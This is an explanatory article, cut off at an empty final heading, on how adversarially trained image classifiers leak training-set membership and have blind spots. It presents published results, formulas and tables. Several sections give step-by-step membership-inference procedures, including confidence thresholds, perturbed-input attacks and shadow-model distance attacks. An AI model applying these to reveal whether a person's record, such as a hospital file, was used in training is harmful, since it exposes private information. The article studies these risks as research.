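# Privacy leakage and blind spots in adversarially trained neural networks

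## What are adversarial training, privacy attacks and blind spots?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An image classifier trained in the ordinary way can label nearly every new photograph correctly, yet make mistakes when someone changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. In adversarial training, the developer creates such altered images while the network is learning and teaches it to label them correctly too. This works up to a point, but since 2019 researchers have also found two side effects. A network trained this way can reveal more about its training data, and its protection can be missing on ordinary inputs that are unlike that data.

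### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the network receives an image as a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual rule lets an attacker change every number by up to 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Programs tend to rescale the values to between 0 and 1, which is why papers write the limit as 8/255, or about 0.031.

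An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a network may misclassify an altered photograph that looks the same as before to a person. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input.

Networks from standard training (training on unaltered data) have essentially no resistance at this budget. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network that classified 95% of test images correctly, and it got none of the altered ones right. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a similar result for an undefended face classifier, whose test accuracy fell from 95.8% to zero at ε = 0.031.

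The 8/255 budget is a convention, and others exist. It caps the change to each value separately (the ℓ∞ distance), while some experiments cap the overall size of the change (the Euclidean, or ℓ2, distance). For MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, the customary ε is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, large enough for the change to be plainly visible. An ε above 0.5 would not be sensible, because an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey and no classifier could tell them apart.

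### How adversarial training works

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network puts little confidence in the correct label. Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training set small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built an attacker into that goal. For n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the trainer tries to solve

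min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ( max over δ within ±ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) )

The perturbation δ has one entry for each pixel value. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed perturbation that does the most harm. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who chooses weights that keep even this worst-case harm small. If the total were near zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network on any of the n images.

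Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as an average over the whole distribution of images that the network might be given. Nobody has that distribution, so a computer can only minimise a sum over the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) write the objective this way in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The substitution is routine in machine learning, but it matters a good deal here.

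Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network either, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker is climbing the loss, so "descent" is confusing. It refers to descent on the negative of the loss.) With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training images and add a random perturbation, within the budget, to each.
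2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each of the 3,072 numbers, this tells the attacker whether raising it would push the loss up or down.
3. Move every number by 2 in the direction that pushes the loss up.
4. Pull any number that is now more than 8 away from its original value back to exactly 8 away. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from the gradient computation until the image has had seven such moves.
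6. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights, as in standard training, to lower the loss on them under their original labels.

Suppose that red value of 120 starts at 123 after the random perturbation, and the gradient keeps pointing upward. It moves to 125, then 127, then tries for 129 and stops at 128. In symbols, each move is

x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where α is the step size and "clip" is the projection. When the same photograph comes round again, the attack starts over from a new random point against a network that has changed in the meantime.

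Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the true inner maximum. Its conditions fail for real networks, which are not smooth and for which PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely mostly on experiments to justify training on the perturbations PGD finds. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, it kept ending at nearly the same loss, with no outliers, which suggests that it was not missing a much worse perturbation nearby. They concede that isolated ones could exist. Training with a faster attack that takes a single large step failed at this budget because the network learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that the attack produced but stayed defenceless against PGD.

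The resulting network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of test images under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after standard training, so adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

Two related methods, TRADES and certified training, come up often. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which minimises the loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for how much the output changes when the image is perturbed. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on unaltered images from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 56.6%. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss within the perturbation budget, so it does not rely on finding a bad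 perturbation.

### Robust accuracy and the robust generalisation gap

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The result depends on which attacks were tried. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty, and a stronger attack might have lowered it further. Most researchers now report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which at least makes the numbers comparable. Certified accuracy is stricter because it counts only the inputs for which a verification program can prove that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. It can therefore never exceed accuracy under AutoAttack (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

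The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on unseen data. Song and colleagues measured both sides of it in 2019, using PGD at ε = 8/255:

| CIFAR-10 network (2019) | Training images | Test images | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, unaltered images | 100% | 95.01% | 5.0 |
| Standard training, under attack | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 99.99% | 87.25% | 12.7 |
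| Adversarial training, under attack | 96.08% | 46.61% | 49.5 |

The adversarially trained network resisted attack on 96% of its training images but on fewer than half of the new ones. On unaltered images, its accuracy differed by only 13 percentage points between the two sets, so most of the failure to generalise is specific to robustness.

The gap between robustness on training and test images also depends on the dataset. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), it was fairly small on MNIST, but a CIFAR-10 network fitted its training set completely, even under attack, and did much worse on test images. Training for longer does not help. Rice and colleagues found that robust error on CIFAR-10 test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting,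 and none of the remedies they tried clearly beat early stopping when used alone.

These figures are historical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench at 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, although the average over all 98 models in that category is still 53.44%. Extra training data also helps. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), adding a million or more computer-generated images mostly eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy for certifiably robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people score only about 90% on images altered by AutoAttack, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label, so 100% is not a realistic target at this budget.

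### Membership inference and model inversion

A privacy attacker wants to learn about a model's training data and does not need to make the model err. In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record, such as a photograph or a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studies the hardest case for the attacker, who can only send the record to the model and read the confidence value it returns for each class. This can be enough because models often behave differently on records they were trained on, typically by being more confident.

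Although the attacker already has the record, membership can reveal information that the record does not contain. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' files, membership means that the person was once a patient there. If the model was for choosing the dose of a drug for one disease, membership suggests that the person has the disease. Shokri and colleagues tried their attack on models built from hospital discharge records in Texas and guessed membership correctly more than 70% of the time.

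To score such attacks, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set up a game. Flip a coin. On heads, draw a record from the training set, and on tails draw a fresh one from the same population. The attacker sees the record, has access to the model, and guesses which way the coin fell. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the score counts only what the attacker achieves beyond that:

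membership advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

An attacker who flags 80% of the members and wrongly flags 30% of the non-members is right 75% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.5, or 50%. At 0%, the model leaks no membership information to this attacker, and at 100%, the attacker identifies every member and non-member correctly.

The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model labels it correctly. Its advantage is exactly the gap between training and test accuracy, which is 5% for the standard network in the table. An attacker can also perturb the record first and guess "member" if the model still labels it correctly. The advantage is then the gap between training and test accuracy on perturbed records, called the robust generalisation gap, which is 49.5% for the adversarially trained network. This gap is therefore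 already a measure of membership leakage, even without a better attack.

Membership advantage is an average, so it can hide the worst cases. An attack that identifies 1% of the members with certainty and learns nothing about the rest has an advantage of only 1%, though the leak is serious for the members it identifies. For this reason, researchers now usually report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains.

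In model inversion, the attacker starts without the record and tries to reconstruct recognisable training content, such as a person's face, from the trained model. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), also counts inferring sensitive characteristics of the data as model inversion. Attackers are best placed when they have the model itself and can compute gradients, and worst placed when they see only its outputs, which may be confidence values or just the predicted label. To attack a face-recognition model, the attacker typically picks a person the model can recognise and keeps adjusting an image until the model assigns high confidence to that person.

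Early inversion attacks on neural networks produced no convincing results. *The Secret Revealer* (2019) introduced an attack that first learns the general appearance of faces from public images, then uses this to guide its search. It improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work. Shokri and colleagues point out that inversion produces features typical of a class, not an actual training record. When all the images in a class show the same person, though, those features can still reveal what that person looks like.

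Papers abbreviate both membership inference attack and model inversion attack as MIA, and some privacy defences are also called "adversarial training". *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) uses the phrase for an algorithm that trains a classifier against a simulated membership attacker, penalising the classifier whenever the attacker can tell members from non-members. This is also a min-max game, but it perturbs no inputs and aims to reduce leakage, so findings about one method do not carry over to the other.

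### Blind spots

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) named the second side effect in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. A blind spot is a region of valid inputs, thinly covered by training data, where the model is accurate but not robust. For example, a person can still read a handwritten digit with slightly lower contrast than the ones in the training set, and the network classifies it correctly. But a small perturbation, of the kind that adversarial training was supposed to guard against, changes the network's answer.

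The network classifies the low-contrast digit correctly, so the digit is not itself an adversarial example. It is a good starting point for an attacker, which is the idea behind the blind-spot attack. The correct classification also makes blind spots hard to notice, because a developer who checks accuracy on such digits will see nothing wrong until somebody attacks the digits.

Blind spots and membership leakage both arise because the training objective sums over the training images only. Training therefore directly improves robustness only within the small box of ±ε around each training image, and robustness elsewhere depends on how well that protection generalises. An attacker who can detect the extra protection around a record has evidence that the record was in the training set. Inputs far from all the training images may have no protection, which leaves blind spots for an attacker to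 exploit. Certified training has the same limitation because the bound it minimises covers only the training images.

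## Do adversarially trained models reveal more about who was in the training data?

In most experiments, adversarially trained models reveal more than standard models about who was in the training data, often by a wide margin, provided that they have fitted their training images well. The main evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who compared membership inference attacks on networks trained with six defences against adversarial examples with the same attacks on networks from standard training.

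### The defences and the datasets

Three of the six defences train on perturbed images: adversarial training with PGD, TRADES, and distributional adversarial training, which replaces the fixed limit on the perturbation with a penalty that grows with its size. The other three are forms of certified training that differ in how they calculate the bound on the worst-case loss.

Interval bound propagation is the easiest certified method to follow. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget, then calculates the range for each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. Suppose a neuron subtracts an input between 0.1 and 0.3 from one between 0.2 and 0.4. Its result must lie between −0.1 and 0.3. The calculated range always contains the true one but is often too wide, because both inputs depend on the same pixels and may never reach opposite extremes together. Abstract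 interpretation works similarly but can also track shapes more complicated than ranges. Duality-based verification replaces the network with an easier mathematical problem whose solution bounds the true worst case.

Song and colleagues trained their networks on three image datasets, Yale Face, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Yale Face contains greyscale, front-facing photographs of 38 people under different lighting, of which 1,900 were used for training and 514 for testing. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for Yale Face and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 (about 25 of 255 brightness levels) for Fashion-MNIST. None of the certified methods could handle the large network used for CIFAR-10, so the main results for certified training cover only Yale Face and Fashion-MNIST.

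### How the attacks work

The simplest of their attacks needs only the network's output on the unaltered image. The attacker reads the confidence that the network gives to the correct label and compares it with a threshold τ:

guess "member" if confidence in the correct label ≥ τ

Song and colleagues knew which images were members, so they could choose the τ that gave the highest accuracy for each network. Their figures therefore show what a well-informed attacker could achieve. A real attacker would have to estimate τ, for instance by training a shadow model, an imitation of the target, on similar data. The attacker knows the shadow model's members and can see which threshold best separates them from non-members.

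In the perturbed-input attack, the attacker first runs PGD on the image to lower the network's confidence in the correct label as far as the perturbation budget allows, then applies a threshold to the lowered confidence. PGD needs gradients, so this attacker needs access to the network itself, not just its outputs.

If the network comes from certified training, the attacker can use a guaranteed bound instead of searching for a worst-case perturbation. The verification method used in training can also calculate, for any image, a lower bound on the network's confidence in the correct label under all allowed perturbations. If this bound is high enough, the attacker guesses that the image was in the training data.

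PGD usually moves an image towards whichever wrong label is nearby, so it reveals how well the network protects the image in one direction only. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues also tried an attack that tests the direction of every wrong label:

1. For each of the nine wrong labels, run PGD from the original image to raise the network's confidence in that label, staying within the budget.
2. Record the ten confidence values that the network returns for each of the nine perturbed images, which makes 90 numbers.
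3. Give these numbers to a small neural network that has learned to tell members from non-members, and use its answer as the guess.

They trained a separate small network for each class on 500 members and 500 non-members, then tested each network on the remaining images of its class. This attacker must know a lot in advance, although shadow models could in principle supply the examples.

### Results for adversarial training

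The table shows the percentage of the attacker's membership guesses that are correct when they threshold the model's confidence on the unaltered image and on the perturbed one. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Training method | Yale Face, unaltered / perturbed | Fashion-MNIST, unaltered / perturbed | CIFAR-10, unaltered / perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.85 / 54.27 | 57.12 / 50.95 | 57.43 / 50.86 |
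| Adversarial training with PGD | 61.69 / 68.83 | 58.32 / 64.49 | 74.89 / 75.67 |
| Distributional adversarial training | 62.23 / 64.07 | 57.35 / 59.49 | 67.16 / 64.24 |
| TRADES | 58.06 / 65.59 | 57.02 / 58.83 | 61.18 / 67.08 |

On CIFAR-10, the better of the two attacks was right 57.43% of the time against the standard network and 75.67% of the time against the adversarially trained one. The membership advantages are

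standard training: 2 × (0.5743 − 0.5) = 14.86%

adversarial training: 2 × (0.7567 − 0.5) = 51.34%

so adversarial training multiplied the advantage by about 3.5. On Yale Face the advantage rose from 11.70% to 37.66%, a factor of 3.2, and on Fashion-MNIST it roughly doubled, from 14.24% to 28.98%. TRADES and distributional adversarial training also increased the leak on all three datasets, though by less.

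Testing all nine wrong labels raised the attacker's average accuracy against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 78.7%, from 76.7% with a single perturbation and a separate threshold for each class. Accuracy ranged from 68.9% for cars to 90.6% for cats. The extra perturbations account for the gain, because the small neural network did no better than a threshold when given the results of only one perturbation.

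On CIFAR-10, an attacker can also detect most of the leak without perturbing any images. Thresholding the network's confidence on unaltered images gave an attack accuracy of 74.89%, an advantage of 49.8%. Checking only whether the network labels those images correctly would give an advantage of 12.7%, so most of the information is in the confidence values. An organisation that lets customers see these values would therefore expose nearly the full leak, even if it kept the network itself secret.

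The results differ on Fashion-MNIST, where an attacker using unaltered images did barely better against adversarial training (58.32%) than against standard training (57.12%), and slightly worse against TRADES (57.02%). The attacker did clearly better only after perturbing the images. A developer who audited this network with unaltered images alone could easily conclude that adversarial training had barely reduced privacy.

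### Why perturbing the image helps against one network and hurts against another

A threshold attack works when the network is more confident on members than on non-members, so a perturbation helps if it widens that difference. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 96% of members are still classified correctly after the perturbation, most of them with high confidence. More than half of the non-members are no longer classified correctly, and the network's confidence on them drops, which widens a gap that may have been small before.

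The attack makes the standard CIFAR-10 network misclassify every image. It lowers the network's confidence in the correct label for members and non-members alike, which removes the small difference between them on unaltered images. The accuracy of membership inference therefore falls from 57.43% to 50.86%, barely better than guessing. The standard face and clothing networks behave similarly and correctly classify fewer than 5% of their training images under attack.

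The distributional defence on CIFAR-10 is the one exception among the adversarially trained networks in the table, and Song and colleagues explain it in the same terms. Only about 41% of that network's training images resist adversarial perturbation, so perturbing an image lowers the network's confidence on most members as well, and the attacker does better by leaving the image alone.

An attacker needs to know only approximately what perturbation budget the developer used in training for the perturbed-input attack to work. When Song and colleagues varied the attacker's budget on the Yale Face networks, all trained at 8/255, the best value was 9/255 for ordinary adversarial training and 10/255 for the other two methods. A very small perturbation has little effect on predictions for either training images or other images, and a very large one causes errors on both, but any budget near the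 training value separates the two groups well. An attacker could find a suitable value by experimenting on a shadow model.

The effect also appears in sensor data and in another image dataset. When Song and colleagues adversarially trained a small network to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from a smartphone's motion sensors, the advantage rose from 10.72% to 20.26%. The earlier, shorter study *Membership Inference Attacks Against Adversarially Robust Deep Learning Models* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) also covered SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 raised attack accuracy on SVHN from 56.79% to 64.30%.

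The slides for that study break down the overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. Half of the images in the test were members of the training set. Against the standard network, Song and colleagues flagged almost all the images, so they identified 96% of the members, but only 54% of the images they flagged were members. Against the adversarially trained network, they identified 90% of the members, and 69% of the flagged images were members. Their guesses were much more informative, although nearly a third of the flags were still wrong.

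### Does certified training leak too?

In the earlier study, by Song and colleagues, certified training at first appeared safe for privacy, but it made the networks much worse classifiers. When they applied duality-based verification to CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, attack accuracy fell from 54.37% for the matching standard network to 51.11%. On SVHN it fell from 57.85% to 51.00%. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, however, fell from 85.15% to 66.33%. Song and colleagues warn in the abstract that neither adversarial nor certified training achieved privacy, security and accuracy together.

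The full paper tested three certified methods on two datasets and got opposite answers:

| Training method | Yale Face: training accuracy | Yale Face: best membership advantage | Fashion-MNIST: training accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: best membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 11.70% | 100% | 14.24% |
| Duality-based verification | 98.89% | 28.96% | 75.13% | 1.16% |
| Abstract interpretation | 99.26% | 34.10% | 86.44% | 1.58% |
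| Interval bound propagation | 99.16% | 52.10% | 89.85% | 5.34% |

Every certified method leaked more than standard training on faces but less on clothing. On faces, interval bound propagation gave an attacker about 4.5 times the advantage that standard training did, which was more than any adversarially trained network gave.

Song and colleagues traced the difference to underfitting, where a network fails to fit even its own training data. A certified method must account for every outcome that its pessimistic bound cannot rule out, including outcomes that no real perturbation could produce, so it needs a larger network than adversarial training does. The networks were still able to fit 1,900 faces, with training accuracy near 99%, but they underfit 60,000 pictures of clothing. A network that underfits behaves much the same on its training images as on other images, so an attacker has little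 to detect. For example, the certified CIFAR-10 network in the earlier study correctly classified 68.57% of its training images and 66.33% of its test images.

Song and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. First, they varied the width of the Yale Face network trained with interval bound propagation. As the network got wider, its certified accuracy on training images and the attacker's accuracy rose together. Past a certain width both fell, because the bound is looser in a larger network and the training images are once again harder to fit.

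A further experiment used CIFAR-10 and duality-based verification again, the combination that had seemed safe, but with only a fifth of the training images and smaller perturbation budgets. The network could now fit its training data, and the leak appeared. Attack accuracy was 71.50% for standard training, already high because the training set was so small, and 78.50% for certified training with a budget of 0.75/255. At 1.5/255 the network began to underfit again, and attack accuracy fell to 72.69%. These budgets are tiny (0.75/255 is less than one brightness level), so the experiment is weak evidence about certified training at a useful strength. It does show that the method does not protect privacy by itself.

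The face networks also show why the guaranteed minimum is a strong signal of membership. With interval bound propagation, the Yale Face network resisted PGD on 94% of its training images, and the verifier could certify 90%. On test images, it resisted PGD on 70%, but the verifier could certify only 37%. The bound is thus much tighter around training images than around test images. An attacker who thresholds the guaranteed minimum exploits both this difference and the network's greater robustness on training images, which raises attack accuracy from 66.28% with PGD to 76.05%.

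Later accounts tend to drop the qualification about underfitting. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on the cameras and software of self-driving cars, states that both empirical and certified defences increase privacy leakage. Song and colleagues themselves conclude that all six defences increase the risk. This is too broad for certified training, because all three certified methods reduced the leak on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence supports the narrower claim that certified training leaks more than standard training when the network fits its training set. The networks that leaked less had also learned less, so few developers would want to use them to protect privacy.

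### An independent test, using distance

Yeom and colleagues, who had introduced membership advantage, reached a similar conclusion in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, a *Journal of Computer Security* paper that extends their earlier one. They worked at about the same time as Song and colleagues but used smaller networks and different attacks. One of their attackers perturbs the image and guesses "member" if the network still labels it correctly. In many settings, this attacker did better than one who checked the label of the unaltered image on either a robust or a standard network.

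A pass-or-fail check discards information, though. Suppose two images both survive every perturbation of size 8 that the attacker tries, but the first one fails at 9 and the second only at 20. The second looks much more like an image that the network trained on. Yeom and colleagues therefore built an attack on the distance to the decision boundary, the place where the network's answer changes. For an image x with label y, this distance is

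ρ(x, y) = size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network's answer differ from y

Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so they estimated it with PGD. The attack goes like this:

1. Divide the data into four equal parts, a training set and a test set for the target network and another pair for a shadow model.
2. Train the shadow model in the same way as the target.
3. For every image in the shadow model's two sets, use PGD to estimate how far the image is from the boundary. Record the distance in three ways: the largest change to any one value, the Euclidean length, and the sum of all the changes.
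4. Fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts membership from these three numbers.
5. Measure the same three distances for an image on the target network and let the regression decide.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of well-known people, the advantage was around 0.8 in many settings, so the attacker guessed correctly about 90% of the time. The distance attack also beat the pass-or-fail check on CIFAR-10. It used a single shadow model and three numbers per image, so the result is fairly direct evidence that distance is the source of the leak.

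The 90% figure needs some care because it comes from a small training set. After Yeom and colleagues removed people with fewer than 50 photographs, 1,560 images of 12 people were left, and they used a quarter of those, 390 images, for training. A network trained on so few examples will leak a lot under almost any kind of training. The comparison with standard training is also uneven, because the attack on the standard network only checks whether the predicted label is correct. A distance attack on that network might have narrowed the difference. Song and colleagues ran the same threshold attacks on both kinds of network, so their results are better evidence of how much adversarial training adds to the leakage.

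Yeom and colleagues also found an exception on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. There, the pass-or-fail check was no better than looking at the unaltered image, and sometimes worse. As with certified training, underfitting hid the leak. The network had failed to become robust even on its training images, so members had little extra protection for an attacker to detect.

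### How hard is the network to fool?

Distance to the decision boundary carries some membership information in standard networks as well. Standard training lowers the loss on the training images, and an attacker has to raise that loss to fool the network, which tends to take a larger perturbation when the image is a member. Several later attacks therefore infer membership from how hard it is to fool the network.

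*Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage* (Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that doesn't use a shadow model. The attacker runs an improved version of PGD with an adaptive step size, measures the perturbation needed to create an adversarial example, and guesses "member" if its size exceeds a threshold. The perturbation may be as large as the image format allows, because the attacker has no reason to hide it from people. In most cases this attack matched or beat those that require a large sample of known members, although those attacks still had a significant advantage on large networks such as DenseNet.

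Del Grosso and colleagues attacked ready-made image classifiers of four common designs, not adversarially trained networks. They say they wanted an effective attack and did not set out to compare how vulnerable different models are. Their results therefore cannot show whether adversarial training makes a model reveal more about who was in its training data.

The signal can be weak on a well-trained standard network. Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, re-ran the attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network and got an accuracy of 54%. They expected networks to have sharp peaks of confidence around their training images, so they proposed an attack that moves from the original image to the adversarial one in small steps and adds up the size of every change in the highest confidence value. If that value falls from 0.99 to 0.50 and then climbs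 to 0.55 as the new label takes over, the total is 0.49 + 0.05 = 0.54. This raised accuracy to 57%, about what Song and colleagues got with a plain confidence threshold on their own standard CIFAR-10 network.

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can also measure how far an image is from the decision boundary, but the usual attacks need many queries to do so. *OSLO* (2024) reduces the number from around 6,000 to one by preparing the perturbation without querying the target model, then checking whether it changes that model's predicted label. Withholding confidence values is therefore a weaker defence than it might seem.

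Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, counted the steps an attack takes to fool the network instead of measuring the distance it covers. The attacker guesses "member" if the count exceeds a threshold. They used a different search method depending on whether the attacker has the whole network, its confidence values or just its labels, and they tested four standard network designs on three image datasets. Their highest accuracy was 90.54%, on a CIFAR-100 network that the attacker could inspect fully, compared with 82.82% for distance and 85.68% for thresholding the loss.

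That result is not typical. When the attacker saw only labels, the accuracy of counting steps and measuring distance never differed by more than about two percentage points, and measuring distance was sometimes more accurate. Xue and colleagues also compared their method only with attacks that need no shadow models, which left out the strongest known attacks. The method's main advantage is speed. With full access to the model, finding one adversarial example took about 33 milliseconds, whereas training a single shadow model took around half an hour.

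In their 2025 preprint, Xue and colleagues mistakenly say that members need more steps because they are closer to the decision boundary, but a closer boundary should be easier to reach. In the version published at the AAAI conference (2026), they say that members are further from the boundary, which agrees with the earlier work.

Xue and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network either. Yeom and colleagues found that distance can reveal membership in such networks, but the step-counting attack would probably need new settings. With full access, it allows 50 steps and a perturbation of at most 3/255. An image that survives at 8/255 also survives at 3/255, so on the CIFAR-10 network of Song and colleagues, about 96% of the members and at least 47% of the non-members would have the same count, the 50-step limit. An attacker would have to allow larger perturbations to tell these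 members from these non-members.

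## Why does training for robustness expose training records?

Adversarial training exposes records because it makes a network fit a small box around every training image, and much of that fit does not carry over to new images. Song and colleagues offered three explanations for the leak: the robust generalisation gap, each record's greater influence on the trained network, and the extra capacity that robustness requires. These explanations overlap, and the evidence for them is uneven, since some experiments changed one part of training and measured the effect on the leak, while other results only show a correlation.

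### Robustness takes more data than accuracy does

Anything that widens the robust generalisation gap helps an attacker who checks only the labels of perturbed images, because the gap equals that attacker's advantage.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* gives an answer for a simple kind of artificial data. Each record has d values and belongs to one of two classes. Every value contains a faint signal of size about 1, which points one way for the first class and the other way for the second, plus random noise that can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). A single training record is then enough to classify new records with 99% accuracy. Reaching 99% under attack takes roughly

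n ≈ ε² · √d

training records, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. No learning algorithm can manage with many fewer.

The difference comes from how noise adds up. A classifier built from one record multiplies each value of a new record by the matching value of the training record, then sums the d products. The signal always moves the sum in the right direction, while the noise moves it in both directions and largely cancels. But an attacker can choose which way to change each value, so the effects of the changes add up. Together they shift the sum by ε times the total size of the classifier's weights, and with one training record those weights are mostly noise. Averaging n records shrinks the noise in each weight to about d^(1/4)/√n. The attack stops working once ε times this noise is smaller than the signal, which takes about ε²√d records. If each record has four times as many values,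 robustness takes twice as many records, but ordinary accuracy still takes only one.

Some datasets don't need many more examples for robust training. If every value is either −1 or +1, a classifier can round each perturbed value to the nearer of the two and undo any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which probably explains why their robust generalisation gap is small. Where more images are needed, most of them don't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that a network can learn to keep its answer steady around an image without knowing the right answer.

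Long training widens the gap when data is scarce. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting on datasets other than CIFAR-10. Robust error on test images rose from 39.0% at its best to 45.6% at the end of training on SVHN, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% with a budget of only 4/255. TRADES overfits too. The overfitting begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), but more gradual cuts did not prevent it. In standard training, by contrast, test performance usually keeps improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly.

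Rice and colleagues did not run membership attacks, but robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images, so the advantage of an attacker who checks perturbed labels must grow. Better training may not remove the problem entirely. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that a large enough network can avoid robust overfitting under certain conditions, but conclude that some robust generalisation gap is inevitable.

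The gap also helps explain why attackers succeed without perturbing any images. Song and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 test images into those that resisted perturbation and those that did not. The images that did not resist tended to have a high loss even before perturbation, and only a few training images failed to resist. Low confidence on an unaltered image therefore suggests that the image would not resist perturbation and was probably not in the training set. This is a correlation within one network, but it fits the high attack accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

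### How much does one record change the network?

Song and colleagues directly tested how much training records influence a network by removing some of them. They took ten images out of the CIFAR-10 training set, one from each class, retrained the network, and compared its confidence on those images with the original network's. They did this six times, for 60 images in all, with both standard and adversarial training. Removing the images changed the network's confidence more under adversarial training.

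This experiment changes membership directly, but for only 60 of 50,000 images. Confidence varies somewhat between training runs even when the data stays the same, and it might vary more with adversarial training. Repeated runs on the full training set would have shown how much of the change was chance.

Influence and the generalisation gap sound like rival explanations, but on average they are the same quantity. Suppose a trainer swaps one record for another and retrains. The removed record is now just like any other new record, so

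average loss on new records − average loss on training records = average rise in a record's loss when training leaves it out

The same holds for the loss under attack. A wide robust generalisation gap therefore means that training on a record, on average, strongly affects how well the network resists attacks on that record.

Theorists use this connection to explain robust overfitting. They call a training method stable if replacing one record barely changes the trained network's loss on any input. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the loss under attack is less smooth than the ordinary loss, which makes training less stable. In this analysis, the harm to robust test accuracy grows with the budget ε and the number of training steps T, at a rate between ε√T and εT. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial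 Training* (2020) proves that differentially private training, which formally limits how much any one record can change the result, is stable, and uses that stability to bound the generalisation gap.

The generalisation gap is an average, though, so it can be narrow even when a few records have a large influence on the network. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) examines networks that generalise well but still leak information about a small subset of their training data. The gap therefore cannot be the only cause of leakage.

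A training record's influence on a network is also different from the network's sensitivity to pixels. Song and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence uses the mathematics of differential privacy to limit how much small changes to an image can affect the network's answer, but it does not limit how much adding or removing a training record can change the network. Attack accuracy was 64.43%, against 55.85% for the standard network.

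### Why capacity matters

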